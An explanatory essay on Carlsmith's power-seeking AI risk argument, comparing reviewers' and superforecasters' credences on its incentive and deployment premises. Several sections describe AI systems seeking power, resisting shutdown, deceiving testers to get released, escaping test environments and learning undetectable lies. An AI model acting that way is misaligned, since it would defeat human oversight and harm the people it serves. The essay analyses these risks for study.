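# Credences on the Incentive and Deployment Premises of the Power-Seeking AI Risk Argument

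## The six-premise argument and the people asked to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will destroy humanity's long-term potential, by killing everyone or by leaving people permanently without control over their own future. One version of the worry is that a very capable system with the wrong goals might seek power, take control from people, and keep it. Seeking power means working to gain or keep things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing capacity, access to infrastructure, or a way to stop people from switching the system off.

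The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), split the case for such a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith holds a doctorate from Oxford and was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. He wrote the report for its "Worldview Investigations" project, but in his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he said the views were his own, not the institution's. Open Philanthropy then asked other readers to assign their own probabilities to the same premises.

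Their answers show how likely informed readers thought it was that people would build and deploy AI agents capable of seeking power, a narrower question than whether AI will end in catastrophe. These early steps matter because they depend mostly on human choices about what to build and release.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking, among the many ways AI could go wrong, because a capable agent with bad objectives would resist people's efforts to contain the damage and might plan better than they do. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. An AI system that does harm without seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and people can usually notice and stop it.

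### What counts as an APS system

The argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, make plans and are strategically aware. Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, or persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system if they automate nearly the whole task. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", and he concedes that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

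A system does agentic planning if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and acts on the plan. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system's internal workings don't matter as long as treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour well. It also doesn't need lasting goals of its own, so a system that plans only when given a task still qualifies. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

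An AI system has strategic awareness if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, it could predict as well as a human can what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown, and it would use those predictions when planning.

AlphaGo, the program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows how the properties come apart. It looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, using a model of the game, and picks moves that lead towards a win. That is agentic planning, and Carlsmith counts it as such. But the model stops at the edge of the board. It holds nothing about the computers AlphaGo runs on or the people who operate them, so none of its plans can involve keeping itself running. AlphaGo therefore lacks strategic awareness. (Skill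 at Go confers little power in the world, so it would presumably miss the capability bar too.)

Some reviewers found the definition awkward. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), his completed reviewer questionnaire, Leopold Aschenbrenner called the line between planning and strategic awareness "a bit fuzzy". Carlsmith replied that planning means using models to pursue objectives, while strategic awareness concerns how sophisticated those models are. Ben Garfinkel, in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, suggested testing only whether the system can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked part of this suggestion but declined it because a system that only answers questions about plans, without pursuing anything itself, would pass.

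### The six premises

In plain words, Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

1. Building APS systems will become possible and financially feasible.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them. (This is the incentive premise.)
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would actually meet, than to build ones that would, but that are still "superficially attractive to deploy". (The alignment-difficulty premise.)
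4. Some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. (The deployment premise.)
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In the introduction, Carlsmith states the incentive premise in terms of incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the closing chapter, where he assigns the probabilities, he writes only "build". The reviewers' questionnaire also uses "build", so their probabilities for this premise strictly apply only to building. The difference could matter because a laboratory might have good reason to build such a system for research but much less reason to release it.

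Carlsmith also uses "incentive" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer one that didn't burn. Likewise, the incentive premise is true if strategically aware planners turn out to be the efficient way to get useful work done, even if nobody wants such planners for their own sake.

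The $1 trillion damage threshold in the deployment premise is high for an accident but far short of the end of civilisation. Carlsmith compares it with the damage from Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) and Chernobyl (about $770 billion). Many failures can add up to meet the threshold.

None of the six premises is explicitly about whether people will deploy dangerous systems. The incentive premise covers the motive to build. The deployment premise assumes that some APS systems are in use and concerns whether they will do enormous harm. The alignment-difficulty premise covers much of the decision to release an unsafe system, in the clause "superficially attractive to deploy".

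An APS system that openly seeks power during testing may be very easy to build, but its existence does little to make the alignment-difficulty premise true, because no sensible company would release it. The premise holds if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that someone will be tempted to release, such as a system that does profitable work, passes its tests, and would seek power only in circumstances the tests never reproduced. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore accepts that unsafe systems will look good enough to tempt someone. A reader who trusts developers to recognize unsafe systems despite their appearance can assign a low probability to this premise, to the deployment premise, or to both.

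The questionnaire's layout shows the overlap. Open Philanthropy put the question about alignment difficulty under the heading "Deployment", right after a summary of the reasons people might release unsafe systems. The question about $1 trillion of damage came later, under "Correction". Comparing only the answers on the deployment premise would therefore miss some of what reviewers thought about deployment.

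### Conditional credences and the overall estimate

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Each credence after the first in Carlsmith's argument is conditional, meaning it is the probability he gives a premise assuming all the earlier ones are true.

The first two premises show how this works. Carlsmith gives 65% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070 and 80% to strong incentives to build them if they are feasible. His credence that both will happen is the product, 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. Another reader might think feasibility by 2070 only 10% likely but also put 80% on the incentive premise, which gives 8% for the pair. The two disagree about how fast the technology will advance but agree about incentives. The conditional figures are the ones to compare between people because they separate disagreements about timing from disagreements about incentives.

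These conditional credences are harder to give honestly than they look. To give one for the deployment premise, a reader must imagine a world where APS systems are feasible, the incentives to build them are strong, and safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy. The reader must then judge how likely the premise is in that world. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine it, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

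His own six figures multiply out as follows:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's report puts the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit all six premises, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40% (the questionnaire gave the low end as 0.1%). His central guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

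In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from the note how much his view of incentives or deployment had changed. Even if he had become certain of both the incentive premise and the deployment premise, the product would have reached only 9.9% with the other four figures unchanged. He must therefore have raised at least one of those four, unless his allowance for disasters outside the six premises made up the difference. The 2021 figures for the incentive and deployment premises remain the only ones in the report, and he may no longer hold them.

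### The reviewers and their questionnaire

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers the draft with a list of questions. For each part of the argument, it gave a short summary, then asked whether they found the reasoning persuasive and what rough probability they would give the premise, conditional on the earlier ones. At the end it asked for an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 and for permission to publish. For the probabilities, it asked only for "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim", but a footnote suggested a way to interpret them. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than win $10,000 if the event happens.

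Carlsmith published the first ten reviews on 16 December 2021, many with his replies, in a post titled *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He added Eli Lifland's on 14 October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's on 10 July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to have the review made public in that format. In October 2023 Carlsmith added forecasts from a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

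Four of the ten named reviewers are philosophers: Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, best known for work on the philosophy of physics. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI progress. Garfinkel works on AI governance. Neel Nanda is a machine-learning researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Nate Soares was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. Aschenbrenner came from economics and described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

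At least one of them has continued the debate in print. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) challenges attempts to prove mathematically that artificial agents will seek power. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) challenges the underlying claim that agents with very different goals would nearly all have reason to seek power. He argues that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes a version strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

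Open Philanthropy chose these twelve people, so they are not a representative sample of any group. Carlsmith thanks two of them, Garfinkel and Soares, for input on earlier stages of the work. Not all of them answered in the same form. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, wrote free-standing comments, and his probabilities do not correspond one-to-one with the six premises.

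The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's figures before they gave their own, which probably pulled some answers towards his. On the deployment premise, Aschenbrenner wrote "I'll accept Joe's 65% probability here" and briefly explained why damage on that scale seemed plausible. Such agreement is weaker evidence than the same number from someone who had not seen Carlsmith's.

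## Why the report gives 80% to incentives and 65% to harmful deployment

The reviewers had Carlsmith's reasons as well as his numbers. The 80% and the 65% are each his overall judgment after weighing a list of considerations, not the result of a calculation. He explains each number briefly in his closing chapter and argues for them at greater length in his chapters on incentives and deployment.

### Why people would build planners

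Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate powerful kinds of work, such as research, engineering and strategy. He asks whether the machines that do it will be APS systems, which also make plans and understand how power could be useful to them.

Carlsmith starts with reasons to doubt the incentives premise, drawing heavily on an unpublished list by Garfinkel. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to require planning, and perhaps most valuable tasks won't either. Specialisation is often useful, and a highly specialised system may have little need for a broad understanding of the world. In his view, the AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which could be evidence about which systems will be in demand later. Developers might also avoid planners because they are dangerous, or because a system with these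 properties might deserve moral consideration. He expects plenty of other AI to exist alongside any APS systems, and he accepts that APS systems may never matter very much.

Even so, he thinks AI progress will probably push towards them, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Planning lets a system choose actions by their predicted results, which matters most in complicated and unfamiliar settings that offer few chances for trial and error. A company launching a product, a general, and a team designing an expensive experiment all get only a few attempts, so they have to model how actions lead to outcomes and pick the actions whose outcomes look best. He thinks a system that couldn't do this would be severely limited.

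Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. It is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other people and notice ways to reach a goal. A system that plans a military campaign or helps a company beat a rival must recognise ways of gaining power, because its task is to use them. It is hard to see how a developer could teach a system about all of these ways except those that apply to its own situation.

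Carlsmith doubts that limiting AI to giving advice, and leaving the acting to people, would stop it from planning. A very capable forecasting system might do better if it planned which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. This supports the case for planning more than the case for strategic awareness, since a forecaster could plan its own calculations without any model of what power over people would bring. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that people really want to be at their destination, not to get good advice about the driving route. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of AI agents, but expects the pressure towards them to continue.

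Another reason is that planners may be the easiest systems to build, even for jobs that don't need them. Most useful tasks may come with little training data, so automating them one at a time could be slow. It may be more efficient to train a general system that learns new tasks from very few examples, and then adapt it to particular jobs. Carlsmith imagines developers getting such a system by putting many AI agents together in simulated environments, or by something like evolutionary selection. Either method could favour planning and a broad understanding of how the world works. Strategic awareness could arise even more simply, because developers already train AI systems on huge amounts of internet text, which probably teaches the systems about their own situation.

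Planning and awareness could also appear without anyone wanting them. If developers train a system hard enough to predict text, it might start making and carrying out plans internally because planning helps it predict. The developers might not expect this or be able to tell whether it had happened. A system could also work out something strategically important from information that looked harmless, or several simple systems could interact in ways that amount to an agent. Carlsmith cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who makes a comparison with natural selection. Natural selection favors only reproduction and involves no planning, yet it produced humans, who plan. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith called this byproduct argument "more speculative" and again put the most weight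 on usefulness.

The byproduct argument partly depends on the usefulness argument because, as Carlsmith points out, training is likely to produce planning by accident only if planning helps with the task. So if planning turns out to be of little use, the byproduct argument does little to support the premise. The argument from training techniques holds up better in that case, because a general planner could still be the cheapest way to automate a job that a simpler system could also do. Carlsmith writes that he would find "a substantial source of comfort" in learning that APS systems weren't uniquely useful.

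### Incentives to build things nobody wants

Carlsmith can treat all these arguments as arguments about "incentives" because, as with the flammable tables, he includes reasons to build things that nobody wants for their own sake. In ordinary speech, only usefulness would give anyone an incentive to build a planner. In Carlsmith's sense, a company that wanted a text predictor and got a planner by accident still had an incentive to build a planner, because it had good reason to build the system that turned out to be one.

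This makes the premise harder to refute than it first looks. Evidence that customers would rather not buy autonomous AI answers the argument from usefulness, but not the arguments from cheap training methods or from systems that become planners by accident. The premise is also easier to misread as a result. A reader who takes "strong incentives" to mean strong demand may give it a lower probability than Carlsmith does, even if they agree with him about what people will build.

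He words the premise as both "build and deploy" and "build", and these arguments support different wordings. The argument from usefulness supports "build and deploy", because usefulness is mostly a reason to put a system to work. An automated manager, for example, earns nothing in a laboratory. The arguments from training techniques and byproducts support "build", because they explain why a system would have planning and awareness once somebody had built it.

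The wording of the incentive premise also affects where a reader should count people's fear of dangerous systems. In the incentives chapter, Carlsmith lists that fear among the reasons developers might choose something other than planners, but he leaves it out when he explains his doubts about the premise in the closing chapter. The legal, commercial and personal consequences of releasing a dangerous system appear under the next two premises instead. This division makes sense if the incentive premise is only about building. A reader who takes it to cover deployment, and lowers the later credences for the same consequences, risks counting them twice.

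### The 20% he withholds

Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that many tasks don't require the combination of planning and strategic awareness, including some that seem to. Collections of specialised systems might do these tasks without together forming a planner. Neural networks might do them in a way too unlike planning for anyone to predict their behaviour by treating them as planners. Carlsmith expects systems like these to be important whether or not the premise is true, but writes that where it is false, they are "basically the only game in town".

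He is cautious partly because people often assume that a machine will need the same abilities humans use to do a job, and his impression is that such predictions have a "quite poor" record. One might have expected an AI to need high-level planning to write complex code or play the strategy video game StarCraft, or a self-driving car to need a general understanding of what was going on around it. A squirrel burying nuts for the winter can also look as if it is planning.

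These examples don't count equally against the predictions. The self-driving cars of 2021 did work with a fairly limited picture of the world. But for code and StarCraft, he says only that it is unclear whether language models like GPT-3 and DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, plan at all. Those two cases mostly show that it is hard to tell from good performance whether a system is planning. Sceptics should be cautious too, since a developer could have built a planner without knowing it.

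Splitting a job among specialised systems avoids building an APS system only if the parts don't form one when combined. Carlsmith illustrates this with the long-term planning of a company's chief executive. One AI system might predict how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. A second would generate plans that the first rates highly, and a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. A fourth would break the chosen plan into smaller tasks and assign them to other systems. Although none of these systems individually tries to raise the company's earnings, together they do, using models of the world to choose actions that serve that goal.

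The combination can therefore count as an APS system, provided its models also cover the effects of gaining or losing power. His definition explicitly allows a planner to consist of many parts that don't plan, and the planning in this example is there by design. The case would be different if the translator, the protein classifier and the forecaster were separate tools whose users did all the planning. Even if each tool were excellent, no objective would connect them.

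People could also do some of the steps, such as approving each plan, which might be a useful check. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people from these steps as AI gets faster and more sophisticated, because slower humans would hold back the whole process. A human who approves everything without really constraining the process makes no difference. He writes that the work people want from AI has many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". Leaving these holes empty would reduce the danger but also make AI much less useful.

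### Why anyone would release a dangerous system

Carlsmith begins his chapter on deployment with a difficulty for his own argument. A technology that is hard to make safe won't necessarily do much damage, because people may not use it. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Likewise, if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he thinks the likely result is that the robots won't sell, rather than that large numbers of them will kill people's cats. Safety failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

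He uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves its developers' tests and gains influence over the real world. That influence can work through people, so a system counts as deployed if people follow its instructions. He treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, although developers often widen access in stages. A system might also escape from its test environment. He calls this unintentional deployment and thinks it could be very harmful, but he is mostly concerned with systems that people release on purpose.

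He then imagines a laboratory, company or government deciding whether to release a system that is practically misaligned, meaning that it would seek power in unintended ways once released. The decision-makers may not know this. Their choice depends on how likely they think misalignment is, and on what they expect to gain or lose if the system is misaligned and if it isn't.

Developers' beliefs about a system's safety depend on how hard they have tested it, how good their tools are, and whether conditions after release will resemble the tests. They also depend on past experience with such problems and on the system's own behaviour, though it may have deceived them. The expected gains from deployment include profit, power, prestige, solving social problems and keeping ahead of a competitor. A misaligned system might still bring some of these for a while, and its developers might expect any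 trouble to be small, rare or easy to stop. The reasons against deployment include lost sales, lawsuits, regulation, harm to the developers and their families, and concern for everyone else.

Carlsmith sets this out as a diagram. Written as a formula, it is roughly:

value of release = (1 − p) × G + p × (g − L)

p is the developers' credence that the system is practically misaligned. G is what they gain from a safe system, and g and L are what they gain and lose from a misaligned one. They compare the result with the value of alternatives such as running more tests, retraining the system or scrapping it. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and doesn't assume that people actually do the calculation.

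As a hypothetical example, suppose a company would gain 10 from releasing a safe system and 4 from releasing a misaligned one, but would also lose 50 if the system were misaligned. Not releasing is worth 0. If p is the probability of misalignment, release is worth 10 − 56p to the company, which is positive when p is below about 18%. If society has the same gains but would lose 1,000 from misalignment, release is worth 10 − 1,006p to society, which is negative when p is above about 1%. A company that thinks there is a 5% chance of misalignment would gain on average by releasing the system, while society would lose.

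Carlsmith worries about this gap between private and public costs, and compares it with carbon emissions, whose costs fall mostly on people other than the emitter. He accepts that a catastrophic AI failure would hurt the people who released the system much more directly. But each release may add only a little risk, and these small risks can accumulate. Some people may even accept a real chance of their own death, as people have done before for glory, victory or a cause. Competition makes this worse, because a company that would have spent longer on safety may lose its position to a rival if it waits, and if it hurries, the rival may hurry too. He notes that drug companies also compete hard to be first to market, but this hasn't obviously led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up. He treats how AI compares as an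 empirical question and doesn't claim to settle it.

The number of organisations able to build APS systems also matters, and Carlsmith expects it to grow unless someone acts to prevent this. These organisations will differ in how careful they are, how much risk they accept and how strictly their governments regulate them, so even if most are responsible, some probably won't be. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real developers aren't independent, and the safety of their systems may be correlated, for instance if alignment turns out to be easy for everyone. Carlsmith also worries that developers who spend less on safety could advance faster, so that the least careful end up with the most powerful systems. However, the organisations with the most money and talent may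 tend to be more responsible.

Usefulness limits which systems people release. A system that ignores instructions or immediately tries to cheat its reward system is useless, and even a careless company will test a product before selling it. So Carlsmith worries less about obviously misbehaving systems than about ones that do well in testing and then meet situations the tests didn't cover. This could happen without any deception, because the world may change quickly, the developers may not understand how the system works, and the system may gain new knowledge and abilities after release. Its good performance also makes it harder to resist using.

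To show how strong this temptation could be, Carlsmith imagines scientists who genetically engineer chimpanzees to be much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and work out winning political and military strategies. They don't care about helping people for its own sake, and would take power if that got them more food and entertainment. Carlsmith thinks it would become increasingly hard not to use them. If a new pandemic were spreading and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, there would be strong pressure to let them. A candidate who refused their help might lose an election to one who accepted it. Even if the chimps cooperated at first, people would use them in more and more places, and some of those places would give them good opportunities to seize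 power.

The analogy assumes that the chimps have the wrong motives, so it can't show that AI systems will have them. Developers also have much more influence over how an AI system turns out than chimpanzees had over human evolution, a difference that Carlsmith raises about a simpler version of the comparison. The analogy does give a reason to think that people may use something they know is dangerous if it is also useful.

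Deception could make the filter less reliable. An AI system with long-term objectives may have a reason to get itself released, because release would give it more influence. If it understands what its testers want to see, it can behave well for as long as they are testing it. Carlsmith thinks weaker systems will probably show crude versions of this first, but people who can spot crude deception may not be able to spot deception by a system much cleverer than they are. Good test results would then be weaker evidence than they seem, even on tests designed to catch deception. He doesn't say people will necessarily be fooled, and other AI systems might help catch the deceptive ones. But some people will be more willing than others to risk deploying a system they aren't sure about.

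### The 40% on attractive but unsafe systems

These considerations first affect Carlsmith's credences at the alignment-difficulty premise, to which he gives 40%. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any physically possible conditions. But the premise concerns only the situations a system will actually meet, and he finds the difficulty there much harder to judge. Training a system strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, especially if people keep control over what it can do and where they use it.

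He is also unsure how much easier it would be to build unsafe systems that somebody would want to release. An unsafe system could look attractive by deceiving people, but he calls deception "a fairly specific behavior". The system must care about what happens after its release, expect to gain enough from it, and avoid being caught by people who will probably be looking for deception. He also expects ordinary testing to find many problems in systems that aren't deceiving anyone. When developers are unsure whether a system is safe, the threat of lawsuits, regulation, public anger and personal harm should make them less keen to release it.

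On the other hand, developers may misjudge how well they can predict or control a system with very profitable abilities. Some may know the risk and release it anyway, because of competition or because others will suffer most of the harm. Neither case requires the system to deceive anyone. The temptation to release an unsafe system also depends on the incentive premise. In an appendix that shortens the argument and drops that premise, the report lowers the deployment figure to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look worth releasing.

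He doesn't say how much of the remaining 60% reflects hope about the engineering and how much reflects trust in developers. Two readers could therefore share his 40% for different reasons. One might think safe systems will be fairly easy to build, while the other thinks they will be very hard to build but expects developers to recognise unsafe ones and not deploy them.

### From release to a trillion dollars of damage

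Given the earlier premises, Carlsmith puts 65% on deployed systems doing more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. If those premises hold, people are probably building systems that would seek power if released, and at least some people are tempted to use them. He expects the less responsible ones to do so despite the risk, which would pressure everyone else to follow. He is pessimistic that countries will coordinate to prevent this. He also doubts that developers will ever bear the full consequences of their mistakes, especially since he thinks the greatest harms fall on future generations.

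He withholds the other 35% partly because he expects "a good number of warning shots", smaller failures that alert people to the danger, before any failure on this scale. For example, an early AI agent might lie to its operators, break out of a contained environment or get resources it isn't allowed to use. Weaker systems are more likely to get caught doing such things and are easier to stop. The deployment premise is true only if people fail to respond well enough to these warnings. He gives examples of people holding back from technologies they could have used more. Nuclear accidents contributed to cuts in the use of nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone.

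But he doesn't think people can count on warning shots. Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a quick fix may only hide it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the problem remains. And some people may understand the danger and carry on anyway. He again cites climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus on warming began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. He accepts that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make a strong response more likely.

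How reassuring warning shots are depends partly on why the unsafe systems looked attractive to deploy. If the systems deceived their testers, there may be few warnings, because the same skill would help them avoid attention after deployment. If the developers knew the risk and accepted it, there may be plenty of warnings, but those developers have already shown that they are willing to ignore some. A reader who accepts the alignment-difficulty premise for either reason should expect less from warning shots than someone who hasn't accepted it. Carlsmith doesn't separate the two cases when he gives his 65%.

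His next reason is that the misaligned systems may be too limited to do so much damage. A system that cares only about the next few minutes has little reason to behave well for months to gain power later. A system that is excellent at cancer research but poor at hacking and persuasion would be less dangerous, and might be just as good at curing cancer. But people will probably want AI that can pursue their long-term goals, and current training methods may make it hard to guarantee that a system's objectives are short-term. Specialised systems can also be dangerous, since one that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely.

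Finally, he argues that people have strong reasons to avoid mistakes that would cost trillions of dollars, including market pressure, regulation, fear for their own safety and concern for others. He uses much the same motives to explain the 40%, since they make unsafe systems less attractive to release. He can fairly use them again here, because people can still restrict a system after releasing it, or switch it off when it starts to misbehave. But anyone who already accepts that someone will be tempted to release unsafe systems has accepted that these motives sometimes fail, and should give them less weight the second time.

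Smaller failures can add up to the trillion-dollar threshold, so no single developer need expect to cause that much damage. A company that did expect this of its own product would have an overwhelming reason not to release it, unless it was reckless or desperate. But if a thousand developers each caused a billion dollars of damage, they would reach the threshold together, and each would have only its own billion to worry about.

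## The reviewers' and forecasters' numbers compared

Carlsmith collected the reviewers' answers in a public spreadsheet and later made another for the superforecasters. The table below combines them. All figures are percentages, and every credence after the first column is conditional on the premises to its left. "Deployment" is premise 4, which the spreadsheets call "high-impact failures". "<<" means "much less than".

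| | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Deployment | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
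| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 (about 35–40 for any AI-mediated existential catastrophe) |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | no figure | 95, conditional on feasibility only | 95 for the remaining steps together | in the 95 | in the 95 | >77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | N/A | 2 |
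| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99 (possibly >0.99) | 50 | N/A | >80 | <<1 | <<0.1 (possible misreading) | <0.001 |
| Median of the reviewers | 70 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 | 50 | 85 | 2.75 |
| Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 (median) | 67.5 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters, final round, May 2023 (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

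The reviewers' medians are calculated from the twelve rows above. They leave out the blanks and the two figures Soares gave for his own versions of the later steps. If Anonymous 2 meant "more than 0.99%" in the first column, the median there could be as low as 65.

Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". He gave 95% to something like the alignment-difficulty premise, conditional only on APS systems being feasible, and another 95% to everything after it in the argument. Combined with his 85% for feasibility, these give a total risk of about 77% (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95). His figures don't yield a separate credence on incentives or deployment, so the comparisons below leave him out and cover the other eleven reviewers.

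The overall estimates run from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77% or more, a ratio of nearly four million to one. Seven reviewers' estimates were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. In most rows the last figure is the product of the others, allowing for rounding. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he distrusted multiplying them.

### The incentive premise

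The median credence on incentives is 80%, the same as Carlsmith's, and the range is 20% to 90%. Six of the eleven reviewers are within ten percentage points of his figure. Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace gave 80%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 90%.

All the larger disagreements are on the low side. Levinstein gave 65%, Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave 50%, and Thorstad gave 20%. Thorstad's estimate is the only clear outlier, 30 points below the next lowest. Nobody went above 90%, though there was little room to go higher.

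Agreement on incentives had little to do with agreement on the other estimates. Wallace gave APS systems a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070 and Carlsmith gave them 65%, but both put the chance of strong incentives to build them, if they did become feasible, at 80%. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differed by ten percentage points on incentives and by 65 on permanent disempowerment. A reviewer could be very worried or hardly worried about AI catastrophe and still expect strong incentives to build these systems.

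### The deployment premise

The median on the deployment premise is 65%, again matching Carlsmith's figure. The match is misleading, because only Nanda, at 63%, and Aschenbrenner, who said he was accepting Carlsmith's figure, are within ten points of him. The other nine reviewers differ from him by at least 15 points, in both directions. Anonymous 1 gave 10%, Thorstad 30%, Tarsney 40% and Garfinkel 50%. Levinstein gave 80%, Anonymous 2 more than 80%, Kokotajlo and Lifland 90%, and Wallace 95%.

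The outliers are therefore Anonymous 1 at the bottom and, to a lesser extent, Wallace at the top. But it is odd to compare the deployment credences alone, because each reviewer gave theirs on the assumption that the alignment-difficulty premise was true, and they disagreed about how likely that was. Wallace gave 30% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, but thought enormous damage almost certain if it was true. Anonymous 1 gave the premise 80%, but put the chance of such damage at only 10% if it was true.

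Multiplying the two credences gives each person's probability that both premises hold, assuming APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong. Carlsmith's is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%, the same as Aschenbrenner's. Wallace's is 28.5%, so he isn't an outlier on this measure. Tarsney's is 20%. Anonymous 1's is still low at 8%, close to Garfinkel's 7.5%. Thorstad's is 0.03%, almost entirely because of his 0.1% credence on alignment difficulty. At the high end, Kokotajlo and Lifland are both at 67.5%, Levinstein is at 52% and Nanda is at 44%.

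Three of the ten reviewers who answered both questions are within ten points of Carlsmith on the combined figure. The other seven are still widely scattered, though combining the premises changes who the outliers are.

### Which premises divided the reviewers most

The last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, has the widest range in the table, from Anonymous 2's "<<0.1%" to 98%. Carlsmith marked the low answer as a possible misinterpretation of the premise, and without it the range is 50% to 98%, the narrowest of the six.

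Setting that answer aside, reviewers disagreed most about disempowerment, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to people permanently losing control. Their credences run from below 1% to 95%. Disempowerment still has the widest range when the two highest and two lowest answers to each question are removed, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual reviewers. The remaining answers span 60 percentage points for disempowerment, 55 for feasibility, 50 for deployment, 45 for alignment difficulty, 30 for incentives and 28 for the final premise.

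Differences in percentage points understate some disagreements, because the overall estimate is the product of the credences in each premise. Moving one credence from 10% to 1% divides the product by ten, while moving it from 80% to 90%, a slightly larger change in points, raises the product by only an eighth. The highest credence on incentives is 4.5 times the lowest, and on deployment it is 9.5 times the lowest. For alignment difficulty the ratio is 800, or about five without Thorstad. For disempowerment it is at least 190, because of Thorstad and Anonymous 2.

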